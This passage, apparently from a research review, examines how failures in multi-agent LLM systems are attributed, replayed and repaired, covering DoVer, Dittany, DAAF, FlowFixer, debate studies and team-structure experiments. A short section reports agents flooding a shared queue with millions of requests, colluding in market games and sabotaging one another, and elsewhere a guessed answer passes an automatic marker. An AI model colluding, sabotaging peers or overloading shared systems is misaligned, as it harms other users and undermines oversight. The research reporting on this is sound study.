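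| Corrupted search | Failed runs | Correctly found, later results fixed | Correctly found, later steps regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91 | 88% | 92% |
| Second | 51 | 59% | 14% |

In one of the questions, the agent has to name the president of a country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's country of birth. The agent's three searches led to Indonesia, then East Timor, then Francisco Guterres. Pothuru and colleagues replaced "East Timor" in the second search with "Chris Harrison", and the agent failed. Replaying the run with the later results held fixed correctly identified the second search as the source of the failure, while regenerating those results pointed to the first search.

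The first search was probably wrongly identified as the cause of the failure because regeneration repaired more than the method intended. The software deleted everything after the first search, so the agent had to redo the second search, this time with clean documents, and the corrupted fact disappeared.

Fixed replay tests whether the rest of the recorded run could have supported the right answer, while regeneration tests whether the agents would have reached it if they had continued from the corrected step. Suppose the castle planner leaves out the year, so the searcher reports the 2025 prices. In a fixed replay, the developer adds the year but keeps the searcher's report. The writer still sees the old prices and answers $25, so the planner appears blameless. In regeneration, the searcher responds to the new instruction and finds the 2026 prices, and the team answers $30.

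A developer who wants to know whether a better instruction would help needs to regenerate the steps that follow it, because in real use the later agents will react to the new instruction. DoVer and the other replay experiments in this section all do this. However, a regenerated run may succeed because the agents got another attempt rather than because of the correction.

Fixed replay was not clearly better than reading the trace, either. A model that only read the trace found the second search in 49% of runs. It was right 25 times, compared with 30 for fixed replay, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The model and both replay methods had access to the correct answer to the question.

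All these verdicts are less certain because agents can recover by themselves. When Pothuru and colleagues changed a fact in the first or second search, the agent still reached the right answer about 70% of the time, often because it found unaltered evidence later. A real mistake can therefore do no harm. Recovery can also make a useless edit look effective, if the agent would have recovered from that step without it. They had not yet tested restarting the agent without inserting an error, so the changed fact may not have caused some of the failures.

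### Would a plain rerun have worked?

A failed run may succeed on a second try even without an edit. To measure the edit's effect, an experimenter has to restart from the same step equally often with and without it. *DoVer* reports no such control, so its success rates don't show how much the edits contributed.

The missing control affects the verdicts too. If a team has a 30% chance of succeeding from a given step without any edit, at least two of three reruns will succeed about 22% of the time, and DoVer would count each such case as a validated diagnosis. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B replaced GPT-4o in writing the diagnoses and edits, 11.3% of reruns on the harder GAIA set still succeeded, compared with 17.6% with GPT-4o. The smaller model may have written nearly as many good edits, or some of the successes with both models may have been luck.

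*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured plain reruns on 536 failures from three multi-agent systems, with tasks from AssistantBench and a hard version of WebArena.

| Method | Tries | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun after self-criticism | 3 | 4.29% |
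| Full rerun with no advice | 3 | 6.90% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with advice | 1 | 20.15% |

Advice based on the failed final output did no better than trying again, which fits the poor results of the two final-answer methods on GAIA. Advice at a suspicious step did much better, even with one try against three. This is good evidence that the gain from targeted replay isn't just luck. But it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the advice and how much from restarting at a better place, because Luan and colleagues did not replay from the same suspicious steps without advice.

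Successes were also unstable. The researchers repeated each of 54 successful runs three times, and for 39 of them at least one repeat failed.

A correct answer also doesn't always mean that the agents fixed the problem. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The agents never obtained the weather records, either in the original run or in a plain rerun. In the rerun, they guessed 30% from general patterns, and the automatic marker accepted the answer.

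Canale and Soulis included the same-step control, which repeats the agent's original action. They had selected failed runs that rarely succeeded when restarted before the agent's first irreversible action (3.5% of the time on average). Restarting the same runs at a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. Because the success rate depends so much on the step, each edit needs a control at the same step. At the steps chosen by the best model, Grok 4.7, repeating the original action led to success only about 4.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the model's corrections, so most of the gain came from the corrections rather than from rerunning the agent.

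In one of their runs, an agent handling late deliveries issued the right refunds but failed to send the customer a complete email. Nine models rewrote the email. Seven of the rewrites succeeded in all five continuations and the other two in four of five, compared with one of five for the original action. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, from €2.66 to €12.26. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of five did with the original refund. Without the control, the refund change would seem to have made no difference, when it had actually caused runs to fail that might have recovered.

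### What a replay has to restore

Replay needs much more than a readable trace. For the AG2 mathematics team, *DoVer* saved the full conversation, each agent's instructions and tools, and the model settings after every turn. This took about a thousand lines of code and a few days of one engineer's time, with help from AI coding tools. This case was relatively easy because there were no files or websites to restore. For Magentic-One, *DoVer* adapted AGDebugger, an interactive tool that lets developers edit and resume runs.

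Luan and colleagues' software replays a run without having saved every internal detail. It records each response from a model or tool, restarts the system from the beginning, and supplies the recorded responses until it reaches the step to change. It checks that each new request matches the original and stops at the first difference.

A restored state can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in 24 states of an environment where tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 states when it was 20%. The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, and saving that position removed every difference. Even before this fix, five restored copies of each state agreed with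 one another, so comparing copies would not have exposed the fault.

The differences did not change any final grade, so they were harmless for this program, though a language model might react differently to a failed tool. Restarting the edited and unedited versions from the same restored state keeps the comparison fair, even if that state differs slightly from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that *DoVer* and similar studies do not report measuring how well their restored states match the original runs.

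Matching outputs can also hide differences. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched on every check, and resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the original mismatches were only in the text about when a login expired. But four runs ended with different data in the apps even though every printed output and the test result matched. In another run, both kinds of replay passed every check, but an early login still worked after a logout in only one of them. A later step that used that login could add a playlist only in that replay.

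Agents that work at the same time are harder still to replay. *DoVer* excludes such systems. Luan and colleagues' software records the order of events but does not control it during replay. If two agents finish in a different order the second time, their requests no longer match the recorded ones and the replay stops. This is a serious limitation for large teams, where many agents work in parallel.

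Replay is also difficult when agents change something outside the system. Suppose a team of agents books a table and then gives the user the wrong time. If the developer has reset the test site, replaying the recorded message "booking confirmed" does not recreate the booking there. On a live site, repeating the action could create a second booking. The developer needs a copy of the site that they can restore to its earlier state, or has to restrict replay to runs where the later steps don't depend on such an action. Even requests that only read a live site can fail on replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

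The time and money that reruns take limit how certain any verdict can be. DoVer's 99 edited attempts on the harder GAIA questions required 297 partial reruns, and adding a same-step control would double that. Even then, with three reruns of each version, a developer can detect only very large effects. A developer needs roughly two dozen reruns of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 20% to 60%, which is slow and expensive with a system like Magentic-One.

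Shorter replays use less compute but reveal less about the effects of a change. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the replay method that added so little accuracy in Chen and colleagues' tests ran just three more steps after changing an agent's input, which may be enough to see the agent behave differently but usually not to see whether the team completes its task.

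## Experiments that test whether a diagnosis improves the system

A successful replay fixes one run but doesn't change the system. To learn whether a diagnosis improves the system, researchers have to change the system based on the diagnosis, run it again, and count how many tasks go from failing to passing and how many go from passing to failing.

### From a verdict to a better system

Five things have to go right between a verdict and an improvement:

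1. The diagnosis locates the fault.
2. Something editable corresponds to the fault. A verdict such as "the Orchestrator at step 4" names a moment in a finished run, whereas a developer can change only a prompt, a tool, a document, a setting or the team's structure.
3. The edit is right.
4. The agents follow the edit. In many of DoVer's replays, they didn't.
5. Nothing else breaks.

Each step loses some of the failures that the previous one got right. The following numbers are an illustration, not data from a study.

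| Stage | Calculation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 1,000 tasks | | 200 |
| Correct diagnoses | 200 × 50% | 100 |
| Diagnoses that yield a usable edit | 100 × 60% | 60 |
| Edits that work | 60 × 50% | 30 gained |
| Earlier successes that now fail | 800 × 2% | 16 lost |
| Net gain | 30 − 16 | 14 |

The success rate rises from 80.0% to 81.4%. In symbols, with F failures and S successes before the change:

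net gain = F × d × e × w − S × r

Here d is the share of failures with a correct diagnosis, e the share of those diagnoses that yield a usable edit, w the share of edits that work, and r the regression rate.

Perfect diagnosis would raise the net gain from 14 tasks to 44. Halving the regression rate would add 8 tasks, as much as raising the share of correct diagnoses from 50% to about 63%. A regression rate of 3.75% would cancel the gain. Regressions matter more as a system improves, because it has fewer failures to fix and more successes to lose. If the system already succeeded on 950 of the 1,000 tasks, it would gain about 8 tasks and lose 19 at the same percentages.

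The calculation assumes that each edit fixes only the failure that prompted it and that edits based on wrong diagnoses have no effect. In practice, one good edit to a prompt can fix dozens of failures with the same cause, and a bad edit can make the system much worse.

### Rescuing runs with feedback

*AgenTracer* uses the diagnosis directly as feedback instead of searching for a part of the system to edit. After a team fails a task, AgenTracer-8B reads the trace without the correct answer, and the team gets the model's written reasoning for its next attempt. This continues for three rounds. The paper compares this method with Self-Refine and CRITIC, two older ways of having a model criticise and revise an answer, both running on GPT-4.1.

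The *AgenTracer* abstract reports gains of 4.8% to 14.2% for systems such as MetaGPT and MaAS, which assembles a team to suit each question. In the detailed results, OWL gained 4.8% on GAIA questions, and MaAS gained 14.2% on a set of mathematics problems. But after three rounds of CRITIC's feedback, MaAS's accuracy on GAIA fell by 5.5%.

These gains are rescues of individual tasks, because the feedback doesn't change the team's prompts, tools or structure. The comparison also has no group that retried without feedback. Self-Refine and CRITIC had the same number of rounds, so the content of the feedback probably mattered, but a method that makes a team worse is a weak baseline.

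Accuracy fell with CRITIC's feedback, which couldn't happen if a team retried only its failures and kept its successes. The retries must have included some tasks that the team had already solved, although the description mentions feedback only on failed runs. If so, AgenTracer's gains are already net of any tasks that its feedback caused the team to fail. The 4.8% gain may partly reflect familiarity, since AgenTracer-8B was trained on OWL traces and GAIA questions. It was not trained on MaAS traces.

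*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier, while the team is still working. It uses the user's request to determine which results the team needs and what conditions each must meet, then checks results as they arrive. If a step fails even though its inputs were good enough, Dittany repeats it. If something is missing, Dittany adds or changes later steps and keeps the results that still pass their checks.

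One example is a family trip with a $3,000 budget. The team finds lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each is valid on its own, but together they cost $3,600. Transport leaves $2,280 for lodging, and the team has found nothing suitable for less than that, so choosing again from the same list won't help. Dittany keeps the route and transport, adds a new search for lodging, and ends with a plan that costs $2,700.

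The test covered 30 open-source applications with 300 tasks each. Dittany raised the success rate across the 9,000 tasks from 58.01% to 84.76%, using about 18% more tokens. The best of four other recovery methods, Reflexion, reached 63.48%. Dittany rescued 2,838 of the 3,779 failures but lost 431 of the 5,221 successes, or about 8%, which is four times the rate in the illustration. The rescues outnumbered the losses only because there were so many failures to rescue. Some of the 431 lost tasks would probably have failed on a second run even without Dittany, and some of the rescued tasks would probably have succeeded.

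Recovery can also make results worse. The applications scored 58.01% with no recovery, and two of the four comparison methods scored lower than that. A version of Dittany that could only repeat individual steps also scored lower, at 52.54%, while a version that could only add or change steps reached 69.17%.

Eight of the 30 applications account for about 80% of the net gain, and each had succeeded on at most a third of its tasks. One, which analyses stocks, left out a required measure of volatility in 279 of its 300 runs. Dittany rescued 276 of those runs, one at a time. So many rescues from the same fault are a sign that the application needs a lasting repair. A developer who noticed the pattern could try adding the calculation to the application once, which would be cheaper and would keep working without Dittany.

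### Lasting changes to prompts, documents and workflows

A lasting repair has to start from something a developer can edit. *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures to editable parts of a system instead of to agents or steps. The experiments used a customer-service agent for a telephone company, on tasks whose outcome a program can check. The agent had five editable parts: two prompts, a policy document, a technical-support procedure, and a setting for making several tool calls at once. Each part had one replacement, written in advance. For example, the replacement for the support procedure turned a manual into a workflow.

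To learn when each replacement helps, the researchers took 220 training tasks and made the five replacements one after another, in two random orders. They ran each task twice at every stage, including before any replacement, for a total of 5,280 runs. This procedure applies the Shapley method described earlier to edits instead of agents. They then trained a small model to predict the effect of each replacement from the trace of a new run, without the correct answer or a replay.

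The test used 114 other tasks. The unchanged agent had failed 83 of them and completed 31. Each method could choose one replacement per task, and the agent then ran each task three more times.

| Method | Right part named | Failures recovered | Successes lost | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun, no edit | – | 12.05% | – | 28.66% |
| A language model chooses the part | 40.96% | 35.74% | 19.35% | 47.95% |
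| DAAF | 80.72% | 62.65% | 3.23% | 71.93% |

This experiment comes much closer to testing lasting repair than AgenTracer's or Dittany's. The replacements are versioned files and settings that a developer could leave in place, the tasks are new, and the researchers counted both gains and losses.

The plain rerun's overall success rate implies that about 8 of the 31 earlier successes failed when rerun with nothing changed. Six failed after the language model's edits, and one failed with DAAF. The language model's 19.35% regression rate is therefore not evidence that its edits did harm.

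But the results may provide little evidence about diagnosing individual failures. Yuan and colleagues also report a combined score that penalises unnecessary edits. DAAF scored 68.02%, which is possible only if it flagged all 114 runs as needing a change, including the 31 successes. Their analysis of further edits treats the support procedure as the part that DAAF had already replaced, so DAAF may have chosen the new procedure for nearly every task. Installing the new procedure for every task, without any diagnosis, would settle whether diagnosing individual failures helped, but the main results do not include this comparison. If that did equally well, the experiment would still show that data from controlled edits can identify a good lasting repair, but the developer would need to identify it only once.

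The edits also affected one another. Four of the five replacements changed the outcome about 1% of the time or less when made alone, but 21% to 31% of the time once other replacements were in place. Adding the new instruction prompt to DAAF's edit raised recovery from 62.65% to 81.53% without increasing the losses. A developer who tests edits separately and discards those with no effect could discard a useful one.

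*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced FlowFixer, which, unlike DAAF, writes new edits. It repairs applications from Dify, Coze and n8n, platforms where people build workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. Each box, or node, holds a prompt, a tool, a condition or some code, so naming the faulty node already tells the developer what to edit.

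FlowFixer first uses a language model to write checks for every node in a simple formal language. The checks test whether the required inputs and outputs exist, whether the nodes ran in a sensible order, and whether each output fits the request and the earlier results. FlowFixer then compares the trace with these checks and marks nodes with many violations as suspect, especially early nodes, whose mistakes can spread further. Finally, it picks one of 16 types of root cause and writes a patch that inserts, removes, replaces, appends or swaps parts of the workflow.

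In one case, a workflow that planned a summer trip to Iceland suggested activities unsuitable for summer and did not suggest any hotels. The checks showed that the node that split the request into sub-tasks had left out the season and accommodation. FlowFixer rewrote that node's prompt to keep the traveller's constraints. In another case, FlowFixer added a node to reject badly formatted questions but did not connect the next node to it. A check of the patch caught the missing connection before any rerun, and the next patch added it. Preliminary checks like this one caught 84.6% of the bad patches, and almost all the patches they rejected were bad.

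FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of 443 failures, compared with 43.7% to 59.4% for six other methods. Its changes are lasting, but the test measures only rescue, meaning whether the patched workflow succeeds on the inputs that had failed before. A prompt that fixed the Iceland trip but made the system fail on every winter holiday would still count as a successful repair. Ma and colleagues report no results on other inputs and no reruns of the unpatched workflow, so using the 71.3% in the formula above would require guessing the regression rate.

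### Cause chains for ordinary software

Experiments on ordinary software are cleaner, because developers have already written tests that show whether a repair works and whether it breaks something else. Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, gave coding agents a diagnosis of the program they had to repair, without changing the agents themselves.

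The tool FORECAST runs failing and passing tests and records which branches the program takes, how values compare, and which functions call which. It then lists up to ten points where the failing runs differ from the passing ones, in the order they occur, and adds this list to the end of the bug report. The list is evidence about the failure but doesn't prove its cause, because FORECAST never changes the program to see whether the failure disappears.

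Five coding agents tried to fix 300 real bugs, with and without the diagnosis. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, they completed 48.5% of the repairs without it and 70.9% with it. Using Qwen3.5, an open model, they completed 31.2% without it and 56.1% with it. A repair counted only if the failing tests now passed and the other tests still did. The experiment therefore measured lasting repairs and checked for regressions, but the repairs were to programs rather than to agents.

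The diagnosis also helped when it did not point to the code developers had changed. With Haiku, the gain was 23.7 percentage points when the chain named a file from the developers' fix and 20.7 points when it did not. Smytzek and colleagues think the chain still narrows the search by showing which code the failing test uses and which values differ.

The study's most useful evidence on this question comes from altered diagnoses. The table shows how many of the 300 bugs one agent, mini-SWE-agent, fixed using Qwen3.5. Figures with decimals are averages over three runs.

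| Added to the bug report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 118.0 |
| The cause chain of a different bug | 119 |
| Only the locations from the right chain | 125 |
| The right causes in random order | 150 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 |
| The right cause chain | 198.3 |
| The right cause chain and the test output | 234 |

A wrong diagnosis did no better than none, so the gain comes from the chain's information about the particular bug, not just from a longer or more confident prompt. The locations alone, the closest equivalent to naming an agent and a step, kept only 9% of the gain, and 12% for another agent, RepairAgent.

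The diagnosis drew on the developers' tests, which three of the five agents never saw, so part of their gain comes from this extra information. Judging by the row with the test output, that part is about 40% of the gain. RepairAgent could already run the tests, yet it gained more than any other agent, 45 points with Haiku. Access to the tests therefore can't explain all of the improvement, but the same tests also determined which repairs counted.

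Tests like these are rare for multi-agent systems. FAMAS, which compares failed and successful reruns of one task, comes closest, but its published scores measure whether it finds the step labelled as the cause of the failure. A developer could adapt these tests to any attribution method by giving the repairer the right verdict, a verdict from another run, or no verdict.

### Attribution accuracy and the size of the gain

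The evidence only loosely supports the expectation that a system will improve more when the method diagnosing it names the right step more often. The FlowFixer experiment measured diagnosis and repair for seven methods on the same failures. The middle column of the table below is the product of two published figures: how often a method named the right node, and how often it then also named the right cause.

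| Method | Right node | Right node and cause | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 51.9% | 25% | 43.7% |
| RepairAgent | 64.4% | 40% | 51.2% |
| SelfHeal | 68.0% | 48% | 55.4% |
| GEPA | 69.6% | 48% | 58.8% |
| ReCreate | 70.9% | 49% | 59.4% |
| Scope | 71.3% | 52% | 52.9% |
| FlowFixer | 84.4% | 74% | 71.3% |

Across these methods, the correlation between naming the right node and repairing the workflow is 0.95. But the methods also differ in how they write patches, and the correlation depends heavily on the best and worst of them. Scope ranked second at naming the node but fifth at repair. SWE-agent repaired far more failures than it fully diagnosed, so at least 18% of the failures got a successful patch without a correct diagnosis. Some of those patches may have worked for other reasons, and some workflows may have succeeded on the second run even without a patch.

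A correct diagnosis also doesn't always lead to a fix. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) describes PROBE, which diagnoses an agent's failed attempt at a software task and guides one further attempt. On 257 unresolved tasks, it diagnosed 65.37% correctly and recovered 21.79%, so at least two thirds of the correct diagnoses did not lead to a recovery. On the part of the test that concerned faults in cloud services, PROBE and the best competing method were equally accurate, at 44.90%, but PROBE recovered 30.61% of the tasks and the other method 16.33%. These percentages fit a set of 49 tasks, with 15 recoveries against 8, so the size of the difference is uncertain. PROBE's guidance for the next attempt is a plausible explanation for the difference, since accuracy clearly wasn't the cause.

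The link between correct diagnosis and successful repair looks stronger in *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark where agents repair faults in live cloud software. When an agent's diagnosis was right, its repair worked 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent. Agents with wrong diagnoses sometimes succeeded too, either because they recognised a symptom and knew a remedy for it, or because they saw that the fault persisted and tried something else. This took longer, with one agent averaging 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one. Faults that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair, so these figures don't show how much the diagnosis itself contributed.

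Knowing why something failed seems to matter more for repair than knowing where. When Ma and colleagues removed FlowFixer's list of root causes, its accuracy at identifying the failing node fell only from 84.4% to 80.2%. But its accuracy on the cause fell from 87.9% to 54.4%, and its repair rate from 71.3% to 53.5%. This fits the cause-chain result, where locations alone helped very little. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) also reports that three different improvement methods all did better when their feedback used failure types drawn from the system being improved. Step-level accuracy, the main score in attribution research, doesn't measure whether the stated reason is correct, so it may miss much of what makes a diagnosis useful.

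How much harm a wrong diagnosis does depends on how the system uses it. The coding agents could read an irrelevant cause chain, find that it didn't fit, and carry on, but an edit to a prompt or a setting takes effect even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. When Yuan and colleagues kept the rest of DAAF but didn't train it to predict each edit's effect, it recovered only 4.42% of the failures, while rerunning the agent unchanged recovered 12.05%. A developer can therefore use a less accurate method if an agent or a person will check its advice, but needs a more accurate one if the edits are applied automatically.

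In *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared repairs that matched the diagnosis with repairs that did not, on tasks they had not used to choose the repairs. Their method, DARC, uses failures on development tasks to identify one dominant problem for each type of task, and allows only repairs that suit that problem. For household tasks in a text game, the problem was invalid actions and the repair was a guard against them. For AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps, the problem was a lack of knowledge about procedures. They fixed the choice of repairs before the test.

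The agent solved 70.24% of AppWorld tasks with matched remedies, 64.88% with remedies meant for a different problem, and 61.90% with a generic set. These percentages fit a total of 168 tasks, which would put matched remedies nine tasks ahead of mismatched ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The gap between matched and mismatched remedies was larger on the household tasks and on a set of financial questions. In all three settings, the benchmark's own grader determined whether the agent moved on to the next remedy, and an agent in real use would not have that grader.

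On the household tasks, a search through every available remedy, with no diagnosis, matched DARC's accuracy but involved many more combinations. With a handful of possible edits and a reliable way to score the results, a developer may do just as well by trying them all, and a diagnosis mainly saves time. A diagnosis should be more useful when each test run is expensive or when the possible edits are too many to list, as they are for a team of agents with long prompts and dozens of tools.

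## Experiments on the structure of agent teams

Editing one agent's prompt or one tool helps only if that prompt or tool caused the failure. A team can fail even when each agent acts reasonably on the information it has. The developer then has to reorganise the team, give it a stronger model, or use fewer agents.

### Failures that no single agent causes

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on groups of agents running on its Claude models. In one, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. The facts that should have decided the choice were split among individual agents, who each knew some that the others didn't.

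Suppose four agents all know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. If all points count equally, each agent correctly judges that its own evidence favours A by three to one, although the group's combined evidence favours B by four to three. If one agent shares its private point, the others still see three points for A and two for B. Correcting that agent alone would therefore not change the vote, so the run would have no decisive error.

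Anthropic ran this test 400 times per model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. The groups failed because the agents didn't share the deciding facts or didn't give them enough weight.

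In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This might have caused little trouble if only one agent had done it, but stopping one would still have left the others flooding the queue.

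Copies of the same model are especially prone to such pile-ups because they tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". Copies can also make the same mistakes, so a checking agent that runs on the same model may miss more errors than a developer expects. Anthropic also saw agents collude in market games and sabotage one another when their instructions conflicted.

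### How a group settles on a wrong answer

Groups can also reach a wrong answer when one member has the right one and tells the others. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates, in which agents answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They ran 7,300 tasks on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics, using open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. They built a list of communication failures from 3,211 multi-round debates that ended with a wrong answer.

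The list has six broad groups: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from mistakes, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. It covers how answers change during a discussion in more detail than MAST does. A language model did most of the sorting. As a check, three people each described what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates without seeing the list, and 93.4% of the errors they described matched one of its specific types.

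Suppose three agents debate the mall question. Two answer "bookshop". The third answers "restaurant" and points out that the question asks about revenue relative to rent. The group can still lose the right answer in three ways:

- The other two ignore the objection.
- The third agent sees that it is outnumbered and changes its answer.
- It holds its position and loses the vote.

Pitre and colleagues found that agents who started with the right answer but were in the minority changed the outcome in 5.8% of debates and failed to in 13.5%, so correct minorities prevailed in about 30% of the debates that had one. On ethics questions, they prevailed in 1.9% of debates and lost in 28.8%. About 91% of majorities that started with the right answer kept it, while only about a third of those that started with a wrong answer switched to the right one.

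The researchers also labelled 500 debates that ended correctly, using a prompt that did not reveal the outcome. About 91% of these contained at least one error.

| Type of failure | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Any failure to recover | 37% | 94% |

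Reasoning errors were equally common in both kinds of debate, which suggests that the outcome depends more on whether the group corrects its mistakes than on whether anyone makes them. But part of the contrast comes from how the debates were classified and labelled, because a debate that ends correctly must have recovered from any early wrong answer, and a labeller is more likely to call a consensus premature when the answer looks wrong.

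This is a problem for attribution. In the mall debate, correcting either of the two wrong agents in the first round would create a majority for "restaurant". The earliest-error rule would probably attribute the failure to whichever of them spoke first. A developer following this rule would work on that agent's reasoning, even though requiring the group to answer every objection might prevent more failures.

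Pitre and colleagues compared debates that used the same questions but differed in one feature, though they did not test such a rule. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, because reasoning errors became rarer but groups overruled correct minorities more often. A hierarchy stopped some groups from switching back and forth between answers but did not lower the overall failure rate, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. The study did not cover teams that write software or share files, so these results may not carry over to them.

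### Two redesigns of ChatDev

Roles and authority seemed to matter more in ChatDev, the simulated software company. Cemri and colleagues kept the model the same and made two changes based on the failures they saw in its traces. One clarified the agents' roles and who had authority to end a discussion. The other added a check of the finished work against the overall goal.

| Version of ChatDev | 32 programming tasks | HumanEval |
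|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Clearer roles and authority | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Check against the overall goal | 40.6% | 91.5% |

On the 32 tasks, the original team solved eight. Clearer roles added only three (9.4 percentage points) and the goal check only five (15.6 points). If gains and losses were equally likely, five gains and no losses would occur by chance about one time in 32, and three gains and no losses one time in eight. If there were any regressions, the evidence for both changes would be weaker. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had little room for improvement.

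The goal check may also have helped by giving the team more chances to correct its work. Separating that effect from the effect of the new structure would require giving the original team the same number of extra model calls.

Cemri and colleagues also tested AG2 on 200 mathematics problems, repeating each test six times to reduce the effect of random variation. With GPT-4, a better prompt raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while a new team structure made no clear difference. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from about 84% to 89%. Whether the new structure helped therefore seemed to depend on the model.

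The best version of ChatDev still failed 19 of the 32 tasks, and Cemri and colleagues say that such systems need more substantial changes. The experiment suggests that a list of observed failures can lead to useful redesigns, but it is too small to show how much the redesigns help.

### Five ways to organise a forecast

A cleaner way to study structure is to compare several arrangements of otherwise identical agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the events were settled after the training cutoff of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had the same tools in every arrangement and no working web search. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted how each arrangement would fail:

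- **Independent ensemble.** Three agents forecast separately, and the software averages their answers. If they share a mistake, the average will be confidently wrong.
- **Debate.** Three agents criticise each other's forecasts and revise them. They may agree too early on a plausible wrong answer.
- **Orchestrator and specialists.** A planner divides the question among specialists and combines their work. The planner's mistakes can spread to everyone.
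- **Pipeline.** A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in turn. The later agents may build on an early mistake.
- **Consensus.** Three agents revise until their forecasts nearly match or they reach three rounds. Forced agreement may discard useful differences.

The study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

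Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 for every arrangement. Calibration error is high if, for example, events forecast at 80% happen only 60% of the time. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
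|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

The two arrangements that pushed agents towards agreement had the worst discrimination, as the researchers had predicted. This fits the finding that debating groups tend to suppress correct minority views. The consensus team also had the worst calibration.

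The other predictions were less accurate. The researchers expected the planner to improve calibration, but its team had the second-highest calibration error, despite having the best discrimination. Early mistakes did not appear to spoil the pipeline's later work, and the pipeline had the best overall score. Shared mistakes did no apparent harm to the ensemble, which nearly matched the pipeline at less than a third of the cost.

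None of these differences between arrangements is statistically significant, even before correcting for the ten comparisons. The researchers estimate that confirming that consensus is worse than the others would take about 500 questions, if the observed gaps are real. Most of the other comparisons would take between 1,100 and 2,500. The scores also don't show what happened in individual discussions, so "lost useful differences" is an interpretation of the consensus result.

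The agents may have had too little information for any team structure to do well. Without web search, they had little beyond the market's own details and price history, and none of the five teams beat the market price, which scored 0.152. The study also didn't test a single agent, so it can't show whether using a team helped.

### One agent or several

A team usually uses more computation than one agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026) did this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* by giving both the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers.

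They also give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team passes on from that same material. Because M is derived from C, it cannot contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. In the castle example, if a searcher reports prices without their date, the writer lacks a fact that a single agent would still have. But the inequality assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it sees. It also doesn't apply when team members search in different places and bring back new information.

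Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, using models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team, debate, 38.8%. With a limit of 10,000, the single agent scored 42.6% and a team with specialised roles 42.3%. The single agent also tended to use fewer tokens than the limit allowed. Teams led only with a limit of 100 tokens, where the models barely reasoned.

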